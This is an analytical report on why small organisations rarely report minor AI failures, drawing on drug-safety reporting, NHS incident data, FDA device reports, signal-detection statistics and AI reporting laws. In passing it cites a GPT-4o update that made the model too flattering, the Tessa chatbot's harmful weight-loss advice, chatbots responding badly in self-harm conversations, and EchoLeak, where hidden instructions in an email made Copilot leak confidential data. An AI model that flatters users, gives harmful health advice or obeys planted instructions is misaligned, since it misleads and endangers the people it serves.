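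The first row covers several kinds of ignorance, since some clinicians could not recognise a reaction, some did not know the procedure, and some believed that only serious or unexpected reactions counted. That last kind matters most for low-grade failures. A receptionist might assume that nobody wants to hear about a wrong booking, and under the AIID's rules on "ordinary friction" she would often be right.

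Doubt about the cause appears in two rows, because some respondents thought certainty was impossible and others feared looking foolish if they were wrong. Neither is a good reason for silence, since these systems are designed to collect suspicions. The belief that one case adds nothing is more understandable. A single report rarely changes what a regulator knows, but if every doctor reasons this way, the regulator never sees the pattern. The same would happen if ten thousand shopkeepers each lost an hour to the same pricing error and none reported it.

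The table has no separate row for fear of blame, which is partly covered by the rows for fear of lawsuits and reluctance to report a suspicion. McGregor attributes much of companies' silence about AI incidents to liability, but clinicians mention lawsuits less often than ignorance or lack of time. This may be partly because they find it easier to tell a researcher that they are busy than that they are afraid.

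García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that little has changed since their group's first review in 2009, by López-González and colleagues. Ignorance and lack of time or interest remain among the most common reasons for not reporting. But according to the summary in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, reluctance to report a suspicion fell from 72% of studies in the first review to 45% in the update, and the belief that one case adds nothing fell from 67% to 28%. These drops could reflect a change in attitudes or in the questions researchers asked.

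Most of these studies are surveys, and none of the 65 described its non-respondents, who may also be the least likely to report reactions. Comparing reporters with non-reporters gives better evidence. *Predictive Factors of Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions among Community Pharmacists* compared 277 pharmacists who reported reactions with 621 who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they blamed lack of time, so being busy may not explain why some pharmacists report and others don't.

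The biggest difference was that pharmacists who saw not knowing how to report as an obstacle had 82% lower odds of being reporters than those who didn't. Some of this difference may be a result of reporting, since anyone who files a report learns how to do it. The odds were also 60% lower among pharmacists who saw the pharmacy's liability as an obstacle, so fear of lawsuits may matter more than its place in the table suggests.

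Owners of small businesses may also worry about their reputation. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, a survey of 210 pharmacists in Ghana, 24% mentioned bad publicity for their pharmacy as an obstacle to reporting, and 25% mentioned legal consequences. The most common obstacle, mentioned by 66%, was simply a lack of reporting forms.

### Reports from English general practice

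General practices, where family doctors (GPs) work, are among the smallest organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS). They are part of primary care, which also includes pharmacies, dentists and opticians. According to NHS England's *Primary care patient safety strategy*, primary care accounts for 90% of the NHS's patient contacts but less than 1% of the 2.2 million safety incidents recorded each year.

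Primary care supplied only 1.2% of the incidents in England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which closed in mid-2024, and 0.7% of those in its successor, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE). Those shares come from NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026). The latest figures, for January to March 2026, come from NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). The trusts in the table run hospitals, ambulances, and mental health and community services.

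| | NHS trusts | GP practices | Pharmacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in England | 205 | 6,235 | 10,457 |
| Organisations that recorded an incident | 205 (100%) | 573 (9.2%) | 1,277 (12.2%) |
| Incidents recorded | 752,570 | 1,554 | 3,836 |
| Share of all recorded incidents | 93.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

General practice held 388 million appointments in a year, according to Pulse Today's *GPs deliver another record number of appointments, NHSE figures show* (2026), and NHS England (2026) counted 83 million online requests on top of that. Practices recorded about one incident for every 62,000 appointments.

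Comparing shares of contacts with shares of incidents exaggerates the gap, because much more can go wrong during a week in hospital than during a short appointment. Community trusts are a fairer comparison, since they also see patients for single visits. They recorded between 0 and 14 incidents per 1,000 contacts, while GP practices recorded about 0.016 per 1,000 appointments. Even one incident per 1,000 contacts would be about 60 times the GP practices' rate.

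Researchers who looked for incidents in general practice found enough to suggest that its low number of reports isn't simply due to safer care. In *Patient safety incidents are common in primary care*, 127 French GPs noted every incident they observed during one week in 2013, and recorded 26 per 1,000 patient encounters. A Dutch review of medical records, *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, found 211 incidents in 8,401 contacts, or 25 per 1,000.

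If English practices have a similar rate, about 2.4 million incidents happen in a quarter and the practices record roughly one in 1,600. The estimate is rough because the studies come from other countries and are not recent. Most of the incidents were minor, and 77% of the French ones had no consequences for the patient. But many resembled the physiotherapy clinic's wrong bookings. The French incidents were three times as likely to have organisational causes, especially in office workflow and communication, as to involve a professional's knowledge or skill.

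The gap includes serious harm. NHS England's strategy cites an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 cases of avoidable significant harm in English general practice each year. At the early 2026 rate, practices would record about 6,200 incidents of every severity in a year, so even if all of them involved significant harm, practices would miss at least two-thirds of such cases. General practice also accounts for 21% of new claims to NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims. Patients can make these claims whether or not the practice reports the incident. Some missing incidents may be in LFPSE under the name of the hospital that discovered them.

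### Size, law or infrastructure

Small practices could report less because the law exempts them, because they are small, or because they lack the staff and software that make reporting easy.

US device law exempts physicians' offices from the reporting duties it places on hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment and diagnostic facilities, according to *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The definitions in FDA's *21 C.F.R. § 803.3* also exclude school nurses' offices and employee health units. When a facility that is covered suspects that a medical device was involved in a death, it must report the death to the manufacturer and FDA within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. If a hospital and a doctor's office use the same AI tool to read heart scans and each has a patient die because of it, only the hospital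 has to report the death. Neither has to report a malfunction that harmed nobody.

The exemption may explain the lack of reports from American doctors' offices, but it can't explain the English figures. Contracts require both trusts and GP practices to connect to LFPSE, and both can choose what to record, except for deaths and severe harm. By March 2026, 36% of practices had not registered, and only one in seven registered practices recorded an incident that quarter. The contractual requirement did not get most practices to take part. Trusts have further contractual duties on how they respond to incidents.

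Size alone is also a weak explanation. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* found no significant difference between the median under-reporting rates in general practice and hospital studies. With only ten estimates from general practice and eight from hospitals, the review could have missed a moderate difference, but it would probably have detected a gap as wide as the one in LFPSE.

The two findings are compatible if infrastructure is the main cause. A hospital doctor who suspects a drug reaction probably has to fill in much the same form as a GP, so the hospital's size gives little advantage. For safety incidents, however, most of LFPSE's data comes from software that hospital staff already use to record incidents for their own employer, so the national record is largely a by-product. Many GP practices have no such software, or have a system that does not connect to LFPSE.

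Pharmacies submitted about 2,200 incidents a month to the old national system, and most pharmacies did so through local software. In early 2026 they recorded about 1,300 a month in the new system, LFPSE. The number of pharmacies hardly changed, so the switch of systems is a more likely cause of the drop than a sudden improvement in safety.

*Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) gives the clearest account of the practical obstacles. Health Innovation Network South London published this evaluation of a two-year pilot, which it also led. About 16 teams took part in the second year. Staff had to enter the same incident twice, once in their own system and once in LFPSE, and got no feedback from LFPSE. Lack of staff time was the biggest barrier. Even so, most sites made good progress with recording, and the smaller ones managed with Microsoft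 Forms or a spreadsheet. All the teams had volunteered, so other practices might do less well.

Practices in the pilot also struggled to spot trends because each had so few incidents on record. Many incidents probably went unrecorded. An average English practice has about 62,000 appointments a year, so at the French and Dutch rates it would have about 30 incidents a week. Small size limits the physiotherapy clinic more, because its AI errors might be several weeks apart.

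Small size can still add to the fear of blame, because in a practice with a handful of staff, colleagues can usually guess who made a mistake even if the report leaves out the name. In the pilot, a lingering blame culture limited what practices shared with outsiders. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, describes interviews by Imperial College researchers in north-west London in which GPs feared blame and were unsure what counted as an incident. Dentists have similar worries. In findings that NHS England's strategy cites, 74% named fear of the consequences as a major obstacle to reporting, and 48% were unsure how to do it.

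Keeping reports inside the organisation may reduce this fear. *Patient safety and safety culture in primary health care* describes a comparison in which staff were more willing to report when their own health centre kept and assessed the reports. The centre also made improvements faster, but a central system that collected reports from many sites dealt better with recurring problems. This trade-off is difficult for AI errors because a clinic can correct its own settings, but only someone with reports from many clinics can tell that the product is at fault.

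### AI products in US device reports

The FDA keeps device reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which covers products that use AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found 489 adverse event reports, all about 36 of the devices (5.2%). The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may work well, have few users or have faults that nobody reported.

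*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a different sample of 823 devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product codes accounted for 63% of them. One covers a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports), and the other covers a blood glucose monitor that people use with a phone app (275). The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its own breakdown does not support this, because the four largest product codes contain only 82%.

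Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. They had no data on how often people used each device, so this concentration does not show that the two products are unusually dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to Tesla's crashes in the AIID.

Many of the reports also contain too little information to support an investigation. None gave the location of the event. 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and 73% didn't say whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43%. Manufacturers sometimes tried to learn more and failed. In one case, a user of the glucose monitor refused to go through any checks with the company.

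Even a fuller report may not show whether the AI was at fault. Misidentifying a microbe can endanger a patient's life, but Babic and colleagues found it hard to tell from the reports how serious the errors were or whether the AI component had caused them. Two reports about the glucose monitor were labeled "death", although neither linked the death to the device. The standard problem codes offer limited help. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses a single category for software problems in both conventional programs and AI systems.

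Some AI failures do not fit the idea of a malfunction. A model may perform worse for one ethnic group, or become less accurate as a hospital's patients change. Each wrong result can look plausible, so a doctor who sees one patient at a time has nothing obvious to report.

### How publicity changes reporting

News coverage can raise the number of reports even if a product is no more dangerous than before. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 reactions a month and people report 5% of them, or 50. After a newspaper describes the reaction, more doctors and patients recognise it, learn they can report it and believe somebody is interested. If they now report 20%, the regulator receives 200 reports a month. Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting. Some of the extra reports may concern symptoms the drug did not cause, because people who have read about a reaction are more likely to blame the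 drug for whatever they feel.

Publicity mainly reduces ignorance and doubt about the cause, but does little about lack of time. It can also reduce reporting once a problem is well known. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a survey in which 76% of physicians cited a reaction being already well known as a reason for not reporting it. Reports may therefore rise after the first headlines and later fall, even if the reaction remains just as common.

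The screenshots that led to the removal of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa appeared only after journalists had begun to cover the helpline of the charity that ran it. Such publicity tends to favour products that many people recognise. A story about a fault in ChatGPT can prompt millions of users to check their own conversations, but few patients would know the name of the program that booked their physiotherapy.

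### What carries over to small AI deployments

Most of the clinicians' reasons for not reporting also apply to a shopkeeper whose chatbot quotes a wrong price. The shopkeeper is busy, doesn't know where to report the error, can't be sure what caused it and considers it too minor to matter. But clinicians also have reasons to report, and information to include, that a shopkeeper usually lacks.

Health professionals have professional duties and generally accept them. Only two of 210 pharmacists in Accra said that reporting was not part of their professional responsibility. A shopkeeper belongs to no profession that expects reports about software. Patients are a closer parallel because they have no such duty either. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* found ten studies in which patients did not know how to recognise or report a reaction, or did not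 know that they could report one. The share who gave such reasons ranged from 11% to 73%. Some patients also thought that reporting was the job of health professionals. Similarly, a shop's customer could leave reporting to the shop, and the shop could leave it to the developer.

A medicine has a name and a known manufacturer, so a regulator can combine reports about it from hundreds of doctors. A shopkeeper may know only the brand of a chatbot and not which company's language model it runs on. Two shops that report the same error a week apart may also be describing different versions of the model, if it was updated in between. Doctors keep patient records, so an investigator can check months later what happened, but a shop may have only a customer's memory of the price the chatbot quoted.

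These differences suggest that small organisations report an even smaller share of their AI errors than clinicians do of drug reactions. Other differences may make AI errors easier to report. A wrong price involves no medical confidentiality and little risk of a ruinous lawsuit, so a shopkeeper may have less to fear from reporting it. A chatbot can also save every conversation automatically, whereas a doctor has to write down what happened after a patient took a pill. The saved conversation could show what price the chatbot quoted and why, if the shopkeeper has access to it and can find it.

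## What reports of minor failures can and cannot show

A developer can learn little from one shopkeeper's report of a wrong price. The case for collecting such reports depends on what a large number of them could reveal together. It has four premises:

- Low-grade failures are frequent.
- Many small deployments use the same few models and products.
- A fault in a shared model or product therefore appears first as small errors scattered across many organisations.
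- Pooled reports would reveal the fault earlier than any one organisation could find it.

If a booking assistant gets one booking in 500 wrong, the physiotherapy clinic has an error about every seven weeks. A thousand clinics of the same size would have about 600 errors a month in total. If they reported 1% of these to a common pool, it would receive six reports a month. If they reported only one in 1,600, roughly the reporting rate for safety incidents in English general practice, the pool would receive about three reports in eight months.

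### Objections to the premises

Nobody appears to have measured how often minor AI failures occur in small deployments. The nearest figures come from harder tasks, such as the legal drafting test in which GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. The argument can still hold if the failure rate is low, because even a rare error will happen many times if enough people use the product. A bigger problem is that many of the errors people report will not be faults in the AI model, as at the clinic, where one wrong setting caused a month of wrong times.

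It is also unclear how many small deployments share a model. OpenAI's large share of web traffic to generative AI platforms suggests concentration, but it measures visits to chatbots, not the models inside booking assistants. Two shops with the same model may have different instructions, software and data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes causes within a system, such as its training data, from causes in its surroundings. In one of its examples, a customer support agent sometimes gives generic advice because it has reached a limit on how often it can look up orders. Other shops would have that problem only if they had the same limit.

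Faults within a system can spread much further. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it too flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

Some faults do not begin with small errors. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a configuration error reactivated old code (Srivastava and Sah, 2026, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*). Nobody could have collected reports of minor failures in that time. A security flaw may cause no errors in ordinary use. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Researchers found it and told Microsoft, which fixed it.

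The claim that pooled reports reveal faults earlier has better evidence, but it comes from medicine.

### How drug regulators look for signals

Regulators receive too many reports of suspected drug reactions to study each one, so they use statistics to look for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible link between a product and a harm and warrant investigation. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a simple method developed with British data. It divides the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction by the corresponding share for other drugs.

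The method would work the same way for booking products. In an invented example, one product has 200 reports and all the others together have 4,000.

| | Wrong date | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other products | 100 | 3,900 | 4,000 |

PRR = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 4,000) = 0.15 ÷ 0.025 = 6

Wrong dates account for 30 of this product's 200 reports, six times their share of the other products' reports. If the share were the same as for the other products, about five of the 200 would concern wrong dates.

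Evans and colleagues required at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 99, so the product easily passes. Regulators also use the lower end of a confidence interval to allow for small numbers. The 95% interval for this ratio is about 4.1 to 8.8.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses a closely related ratio. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) describes its rule. For a ratio to count, the lower end of the interval must be above 1, and there must be at least five reports, or three for medicines under additional monitoring. The reaction must also be on a list of important medical events, so a high ratio for a trivial complaint would not count.

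A signal is only a reason to look more closely. Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 new drugs with many reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% (about 82) needed further evaluation. Similarly, a signal about a booking product might come from a clinic that reschedules constantly and would have many wrong dates with any software.

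The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested whether such screening detects drug reactions sooner. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 405 important reactions entered the official product information of the drugs it studied. Screening would have flagged 217 of them (54%) earlier than regulators did, by an average of 2.45 years. It would have flagged another 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. It also produced 1,561 signals that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction flagged early.

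This supports pooling reports, but wrong bookings may be harder to detect this way than drug reactions. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review, explains that reports are best at revealing rare events that drugs often cause and worse at revealing common events with many causes. For example, health records could have linked the painkiller rofecoxib to heart attacks about four years before reports did. Human receptionists also book wrong dates, so a clinic may see nothing unusual in an assistant's error and not report it.

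### Why the ratio is not a failure rate

A failure rate divides errors by bookings. The proportional reporting ratio doesn't use the number of bookings, so a product with a ratio of 6 may still make fewer errors per booking than its competitors. The ratio also depends on how many other complaints the product receives. If the developer fixed a crash that accounted for 100 of the product's 200 reports, wrong dates would make up 30 of 100 reports instead of 30 of 200. The ratio would rise from 6 to 12, although the assistant booked no more wrong dates than before.

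A problem with one product can hide a problem with another, an effect specialists call masking. Suppose 900 new reports of wrong dates came in about a competing product. The comparison group would then have 1,000 such reports out of 4,900, or about 20%, and the first product's ratio would fall from 6 to about 0.7.

Masking is a particular problem for AI products that share a model. If a fault in the model caused wrong dates in every booking product, the share of such reports could rise to 15% in all of them, so each product would have a ratio of 1. To detect the fault, analysts would have to compare products that run on different models or look for a change over time. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends considering changes over time for drugs because a manufacturing fault can begin suddenly. A model update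 could also introduce a fault suddenly.

Researchers often overlook these limits. The review of disproportionality analyses describes an examination of 100 published studies. Many of them overstated the evidence that a drug caused a reaction or used the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs.

### What an AI report must contain

Analysts can calculate such ratios only if reports describe products and errors consistently. The table lists the minimum for a booking assistant.

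| Information | Example | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The assistant's brand name | To count its reports |
| Model version | The language model and the assistant's release number | To group errors from one system and link them to an update |
| Task and error | Moving an appointment, wrong date | To compare similar failures |
| Configuration | Time zone, opening hours, connected calendar | To separate a local mistake from a fault in the product |
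| Date | When the error happened | To detect changes and find duplicate reports |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can combine incidents from the same system. Knowing the version can also make a signal much stronger. If all 30 wrong dates came from one release, and that release accounted for only 50 of the product's 200 reports, the release's ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.025, or 24.

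The error also needs a standard name. Otherwise, one clinic's "wrong date" and another's "appointment moved" could count as different problems. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary, and the EMA advises combining terms that a reporter could not reasonably tell apart. The AIID's classifications, such as sector and type of harm, are too broad for this purpose.

A receptionist may know the brand and the date but not the model version. The developer could fill in the rest from its logs, if they still exist. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days in 2025, so the logs could be gone if a clinic took two months to notice a pattern. Logs can contain patients' names, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports include only redacted or non-sensitive parts, while developers keep the full logs for investigators.

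### Whether minor failures predict serious ones

Reports of minor failures would be more valuable if they could be used to predict serious ones. The best-known argument that they can comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident with a major injury, there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them inferred that reducing the events at the bottom would reduce deaths in proportion.

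Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because the original records are no longer available, but later research gives some support to the general idea. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, found that, among more than 25,000 US mining sites, those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a fatal one. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, studied railway events in the United Kingdom and found that only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths.

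The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is a counterexample. Measures that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent an explosion. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken declining personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of explosions and leaks.

The triangle is therefore defensible only in a narrower form, in which minor events are informative about serious ones if they share a cause. Heinrich's own estimate concerned accidents of the same kind. If a booking assistant mishandles the change to summer time, a patient at a physiotherapy clinic misses a session, but the same fault could make a dialysis patient miss treatment. Reports from the physiotherapy clinic would be a useful warning of missed dialysis, while reports that the assistant misspells surnames would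 not, however many there were.

Even with a shared cause, the ratio of minor to serious events can differ greatly between deployments. Srivastava and Sah express the expected loss from a decision as

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

Suppose the assistant makes two errors per 1,000 bookings at both sites. The physiotherapy clinic's receptionist catches 90% of them, and each one that gets through costs £30, so the expected loss is £6 per 1,000 bookings. If nobody checks the dialysis unit's bookings and each error costs £2,000, the expected loss is £4,000. Counting failures would not reveal this difference, because the failure rate is the same at both sites.

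It can be hard to tell whether an earlier complaint and a later scandal share a cause, as the chatbot Tessa shows. Seven months before the scandal over its weight-loss advice, there was a complaint about its snack advice. The two had different causes if the snack advice came from the prewritten script, as Tessa's operator said, and the weight-loss advice came from the generative feature. The undisclosed problem with the generative feature in early 2023 may have been a better warning than the complaint.

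### Bounds on a failure rate

The FDA warns that reports in its Adverse Event Monitoring System cannot be used to estimate how often events occur. With outside information about bookings and under-reporting, however, analysts can at least place limits on a failure rate. If people report a share *c* of all errors, then

failure rate = reports ÷ (*c* × bookings)

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 bookings and there are 60 valid reports, each about a different error. If between 80% and 95% of errors go unreported, there were between 300 and 1,200 errors, and the failure rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. Without information about under-reporting, the reports show only that the rate is at least 0.06%.

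A range of possible error rates can be precise enough for some decisions. A clinic whose receptionist gets 0.1% of bookings wrong would know that the assistant is worse, but it might not be able to tell which of two assistants is better. If a competing assistant had 20 reports from the same number of bookings, the first would be worse only if its users were less than three times as likely to report an error as the competitor's users.

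Analysts can also calculate bounds when some organisations do not answer a survey. If 80 of 100 clinics reply and 12 of them had a wrong date last month, then between 12% and 32% of all 100 clinics had one. The share is 12% if none of the 20 clinics that did not reply had a wrong date, and 32% if all of them did. The econometrician Charles Manski developed bounds of this general kind, and Srivastava and Sah suggest using such methods with incident databases.

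### Trends in the chatbot and self-harm study

Trends require less information than rates, because under-reporting cancels out if it stays the same. But a change in reports always combines two things:

change in reports = change in failures × change in coverage

Regulators caution against drawing overly confident conclusions from trends in reports. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the system's disclaimer says that its data alone cannot be used to "evaluate changes in event rates over time". EMA lists several reasons why reports of a drug can increase without a new safety problem, including publicity, seasonal use and duplicates. It treats a sudden increase as a reason to investigate rather than a measurement.

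Reports of harm can diverge widely from an estimate based on use, as they do in a study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of individual cases they found in AIM rose from one to three. In the AIID, the number of instances of harm rose from two to at least 10,014, mainly because two entries covered thousands of cases. Their estimate of harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7.

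In that estimate, weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The share of bad responses was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, so the yearly average fell by almost half.

Some errors would not affect this result. If the share of weekly users with conversations about suicide or self-harm were 0.3% in both years instead of OpenAI's 0.15%, all the totals would double and the rate would stay the same. Errors that change over time are a bigger problem. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell during the period, so its data became less representative. If other companies' chatbots had continued to respond badly 60% of the time, the overall rate for 2025 would have been roughly 45% instead of 33%.

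Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation that allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by a factor of about 1.5. Use rose while the rate of harm fell in 58.6% of the runs, both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% could not be clearly classified. The evidence therefore suggests an improvement but does not establish one.

Annual totals can also hide a reversal. On the study's assumptions, the number of harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to more than 600,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 125,000 in December 2025. A reader who saw only the yearly totals would conclude that the number was still rising.

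The trend is clearer when the reports are more complete. US law requires certain companies to report specified crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but they estimated that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the rate fell as use rose in 91% of the simulation runs.

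### The cost of trivial reports

People have to investigate what a large collection of minor reports turns up. If 100 booking products each had a thousand clinics that between them sent in six reports a month, the total would be 600 reports a month. The AIID added about 49 new incident numbers a month between May and July 2026, and a small editorial team checks its submissions. The same editors could process 600 more reports a month only by spending less time on each or neglecting more serious incidents.

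Trivial reports can also hide a signal statistically. If users added 1,000 complaints about the product's slow loading to the pool in the earlier example, 30 of its 1,200 reports would concern wrong dates. The proportional reporting ratio would fall from 6 to 1, and the signal would disappear.

European drug regulation provides a test. Since November 2017, EU law has required companies and national authorities to send non-serious reports to EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected drug reactions. The non-serious share of reports from European countries rose from under 25% to 61.6%. Candore and colleagues compared the signals from serious reports alone with those from all reports.

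Adding the non-serious reports created 5,981 signals and removed 1,337, a net increase of 5.5%. The most common reaction among the lost signals was anaphylactic shock, which can be fatal, so non-serious reports can hide signals of serious reactions. But the new signals included serious reactions too, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin condition. Two experts reviewed 20 of the lost signals and 20 of the new ones, all for reactions not already known, and found none that needed further investigation.

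The share of known reactions that the system detected rose slightly, from 10.8% to 11.2%. The share of signals that matched a known reaction stayed at 13.6%, so efficiency did not fall, although the total workload grew. To find out whether the content of the extra reports mattered, Candore and colleagues shuffled the drugs and reactions in them. The shuffled reports still increased the number of signals by 4.4%, but they raised detection only to 10.9% and slightly reduced accuracy.

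These results suggest that minor reports help only a little in detecting important drug reactions. They do not measure how well minor reports reveal minor faults, because EMA's rule excludes reactions not on its list of important events. A system for detecting low-grade AI failures would have to drop that restriction and accept more signals.

The AIID therefore has good reason to remain selective. Its users need documented cases they can study, and thousands of nearly identical booking errors would make these harder to find. A separate pool could let software count standardised reports, with staff reading them only when a ratio crossed a threshold. But EMA warns that very low thresholds produce too many signals to manage and take time away from the real ones, while high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of real problems. Reviewing every report of a death first does not solve this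 either, since many of those deaths will be unrelated to the drug.

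## Reporting duties and voluntary reporting schemes

Pooled reports of minor incidents can reveal a shared fault only if people submit them. No AI law or bill in the table would require anyone to report the physiotherapy clinic's month of wrong appointment times.

| Rule | Status | Who reports | Why the clinic's error falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on serious incidents | Law, but largely without effect until December 2027 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Risk class, then severity |
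| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the most capable models | Type of developer, then severity |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, with duties from January 2027 | Developers of the most capable models | Type of developer, then severity |
| H.R. 9333 | Bill in the US Congress | Anyone willing | It may be covered, but nobody would have to report it |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Developers of advanced AI agents | Type of system, and no agent broke its limits |

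### The EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. The developer must also investigate the cause.

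A booking assistant is not a high-risk system, a class that covers AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, explains that AI meant only for convenience, automation or efficient service does not perform a safety function.

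The error would also not be serious enough to require a report. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a hospital stay as serious harm to health, but a late physiotherapy session does not amount to such harm. The Commission considers this severity threshold necessary because authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action.

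The error's cause could also exempt it from reporting. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected mistakes, and the clinic's times were wrong because of a setting. If the receptionist had chosen that setting, the developer could call it her mistake.

The draft assesses harm to property mainly by whether something is still usable, and an hour of lost work doesn't fit that test well. The test may therefore miss the ten thousand shops that each lose an hour a month to the same pricing error, even though a footnote in the draft says that judgements of seriousness should generally consider the scale of the harm.

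Small organisations can have duties under the EU AI Act (2024) if they use a high-risk system. Under Article 26, a recruitment agency with ten staff that uses AI to screen job applications would have to monitor the system and immediately report any serious incident to the developer, then to the distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the developer does not reply within another 24 hours, the agency takes on the developer's duties, including the duty to investigate software it did not write.

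The agency might seldom have anything to report. Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. An agency whose software wrongly rejects five applicants because of their ethnicity could decide that five is too few to report. If a thousand agencies using the same software each rejected five applicants this way and made the same decision, 5,000 people would be affected and no agency would report it.

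Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU AI Act's *Article 113* now delays both the rules that define those systems and the deployer's duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect yet. Even after those dates, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

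Under a separate EU duty, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. The developer of the booking assistant's underlying model could have this duty, but a missed appointment would still not be serious enough to report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, which both laws identify mainly by the computing power used in training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes their scope as similar. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". RAISE allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*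 (2025).

The firm that sells the booking assistant is almost certainly too small to train such a model. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that RAISE leaves out smaller developers and businesses that only use AI. The company that trained the underlying model may be covered, but the law centers on catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to at least 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the clinic's bad month cost it $500, it would take two million such losses to reach $1 billion, and they would hardly count as one incident.

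RAISE also lets members of the public report incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a report must contain, including the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The clinic's receptionist could describe the wrong bookings clearly and still have no such reasons to give.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the original New York bill had wider incident reporting requirements, which lawmakers dropped as they brought the text closer to California's.

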